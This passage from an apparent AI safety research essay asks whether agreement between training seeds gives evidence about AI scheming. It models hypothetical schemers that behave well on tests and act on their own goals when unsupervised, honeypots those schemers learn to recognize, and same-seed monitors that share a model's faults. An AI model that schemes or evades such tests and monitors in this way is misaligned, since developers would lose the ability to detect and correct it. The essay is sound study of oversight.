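Suppose the researcher initially considers A, B and C equally likely to be the behavior a procedure favors. The chance that a run behaves as intended is then (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or one third, the same as if runs split evenly among the three behaviors. Learning that the runs agree therefore doesn't change the chance of a good outcome, but it does mean that the runs will mostly share one outcome, good or bad.

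A trend with model size is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose half of a small model's runs behave as intended, 30% follow the shortcut and 20% scheme. Two randomly chosen runs then match 38% of the time. If that figure rises to 81.5% for a larger model, the share of schemers may have fallen to 5% or risen to 90%.

Hubinger's talk includes an example that he credits to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to separate pictures of blue shapes of one kind from pictures of red shapes of another kind. Color and shape both separate the classes perfectly, but he reports that when the colors are swapped, networks always classify by color. The underdetermination premise is true here, because the data alone don't determine which feature a network uses, but the runs still agree because SGD is biased toward color.

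Where runs agree, the strict version of the counting argument therefore loses its support, because that version assumes SGD is roughly indifferent between solutions. Agreement weakens the hazy version less, because it shows that SGD favors some solutions but not what kind it favors.

### What comparing seeds leaves out

Even very high agreement between runs is limited evidence, because changing the seed varies so little. Every run shares the same data, architecture and learning rate, so agreement shows what that whole procedure does. Another procedure might lead to a different answer to the same open question on the same data. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, changing the order of the text was enough to change how far refusal rates fell. Comparing architectures and training recipes as well as seeds would test more of the underdetermination, though any change in the data also changes what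 the models have to fit.

Different goals can also produce the same behavior. Suppose 1,000 runs all have different long-term goals, but each behaves well until it has a real opportunity to pursue its own. The match probability would be 1 when calculated from tests, but close to zero for goals.

How much this matters depends on what a goal is. Belrose and Pope hold that an AI's goals are only a way of describing its behavior, a view they call goal reductionism. The alternative, goal realism, treats a goal as a separate thing inside the system that causes its behavior. They argue that indifference reasoning could apply to goals only if goals came first and explained behavior, which they deny. Belrose later described this as a fallback argument, since the counting argument already fails if the principle of indifference is false.

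Even if goal reductionism is right, two runs that match on every test could have different goals. The essay notes only that a change of goal must show up in behavior "in some possible scenario", and that could be a scenario nobody has tried, such as having unsupervised control of a company's computers. So goal reductionists still need to test the right situations, and both sides should accept that agreement on exam questions is little evidence of how runs behave in those situations.

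Tests so far rarely include such situations. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 gives a model what looks like a real opportunity, and that a schemer and an honest model behave identically on all the rest. The churn between them would be at most 0.01%. Ordinary churn between seeds, which was several percent or more in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' image classifiers, would hide this difference.

Researchers could instead build honeypots, inputs that look like opportunities to misbehave. Hubinger expects these to catch some early schemers but to stop working as models get better at recognizing them. He also warns against simply retraining a model that misbehaves on a honeypot, because the easiest change for SGD might be to make the model wait for a safer opportunity.

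Finally, an outcome can be easy to change even if it is the same across seeds. A new seed changes training at random, and random changes rarely alter the outcome, but deliberate changes can. The altered CoinRun levels did, and so did the center-embedded sentences in Qin and colleagues' study.

Hubinger measures the necessary correction in bits. If good outcomes are "10 bits underwater", about one run in 1,024 (2^10) would turn out well by chance. A modest intervention might then be enough, if developers could tell good outcomes from bad ones. If the gap were 10,000 bits, he thinks developers might have to redesign the training process fundamentally. In either case, ten seeds would almost certainly all come out badly, so comparing them would not show how large the gap was.

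### How many runs are enough?

A rare outcome may not appear at all in a small number of runs. If each run has an independent chance q of behaving differently from the rest, the chance that none of n runs does so is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that is still compatible with seeing no such run, at the 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

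| Runs, none of them divergent | Divergent share that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When n runs all agree, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that would diverge is close to 3/n for n above about 30. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained could all agree on a question even if a quarter of all such runs would answer it differently. With 50 seeds, the number D'Amour and colleagues used for their ImageNet networks, the limit is about one divergent run in 17.

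A small set of runs will probably miss a rare outcome. If 5% of runs diverge, the chance of seeing at least one divergent run is 14% with three runs and 40% with ten.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model share whatever pretraining fixed, so for a behavior that pretraining determines, they provide only one independent sample. Chang and colleagues found that pretraining determined nearly everything about which jailbreaks work.

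Carlsmith's 25% is a degree of belief, so the table may not be able to test it. It could mean that one run in four would scheme, or that there is a 25% chance that the procedure makes nearly every run scheme. In the first case, if runs were independent and researchers could recognize schemers, 11 runs without one would exclude the 25% figure. Excluding a 0.1% chance per run would take 2,995 runs. In the second case, extra seeds add almost nothing once researchers know what one run does, and they add nothing if researchers can't recognize schemers.

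### When would agreement count against scheming?

Agreement between runs would be evidence against scheming if the runs agreed on the intended behavior, on inputs where a schemer would probably do something else. Most of that evidence would come from the behavior matching the developers' intentions. The extra seeds would show that the match was not due to luck.

How much the evidence is worth depends on how often a schemer would give itself away. Suppose each of 50 separately pretrained models gets one opportunity to misbehave, and a schemer takes it with probability s. If q is the share of runs that scheme, each run has a probability of q × s of being caught. If none is caught, the bound for 50 runs applies to that product:

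q × s ≤ 0.058, so q ≤ 0.058 / s.

If a schemer always takes the bait, at most 5.8% of runs produce schemers. If it takes the bait one time in five, the limit is 29%. If it does so one time in 20, the limit is above 100%, so the experiment can't rule out any rate of scheming. Giving each model more opportunities helps only if a schemer that ignores one might still take another, because a schemer that recognizes every test will behave well in all of them.

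The models must also be able to scheme, since a 1-billion-parameter network that can't reason about its own training would pass such a test only because it lacks the ability. Agreement among such models might still support a forecast about larger ones if the behavior stayed the same as size increased, through the point where models begin to understand their situation. Researchers have not measured this across repeated pretraining runs.

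Hubinger's account of high path dependence suggests testing earlier in training. In his view, a model's substitute goals form before it understands its training, so it has no reason yet to hide them. Researchers could train several seeds and compare how the half-trained models behave on unfamiliar inputs, for example whether they go for the coin or the wall. If the seeds pursued different substitutes, that would support the idea that accidents determine the final goal. If they all pursued the intended goal, the path he describes would lack the substitute goal it starts from. If they all pursued the same wrong goal, developers would at least know what to correct and could correct it before the model had any reason to resist.

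This would work only if early behavior predicted later behavior. It may not, because in grokking a network's early approach can disappear when the network finds a better one. A test would therefore need runs with many saved checkpoints, like those in PolyPythias, but at sizes where models begin to understand that they are in training.

Disagreement between runs is also informative, and in some ways easier to interpret than agreement. If two runs behave differently in a situation where only one behavior is acceptable, at least one of them is not doing what the developers wanted, whereas agreement alone never gives such a clear result.

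### Succeeding or failing together

If runs of a recipe reliably agree, developers who use it will tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose ten models are in use and each has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The table compares independent outcomes with complete agreement.

| | Independent outcomes | Complete agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misaligned models | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is misaligned | 35% | 90% |
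| Chance that at least one is misaligned | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten are misaligned | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Agreement between runs makes it much more likely that none of the models are misaligned, but also that all of them are. Whether agreement is safer than independent outcomes depends on whether one misaligned model could do irreparable damage. If it could, agreement is safer, because the chance of having at least one misaligned model is 10% rather than 65%. If the other nine models could detect and contain it, independent outcomes are safer.

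In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Hubinger argues that if advanced AI systems are alike in this way, aligning the first one is critical, because its alignment will largely determine whether later ones are aligned. Developers might copy a successful system or use it to help build the next. He therefore wants safety work to concentrate on that first system. Agreement between seeds would strengthen this argument, because it would mean that retraining from scratch with the same recipe would not fix a misaligned system.

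Low run-to-run variance makes it more likely that models trained with the same recipe will behave alike out of distribution. It is weaker evidence about models from different companies, which use different data and methods. Later fine-tuning can also make models that started out the same behave differently.

For a single developer, low variance makes testing more useful. If one run is safe, the next run from the same recipe probably will be too, so a careful evaluation also applies to a retrained model. Under high variance, the developer would have to evaluate every run, and a competitor who copied the recipe could get a different result.

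But low variance weakens two common safeguards. A second model trained from another seed is a poor monitor if it shares the first one's faults. A developer who finds that a model is misaligned can't expect to fix it by training again with a new seed, and would have to change the data or the training method.
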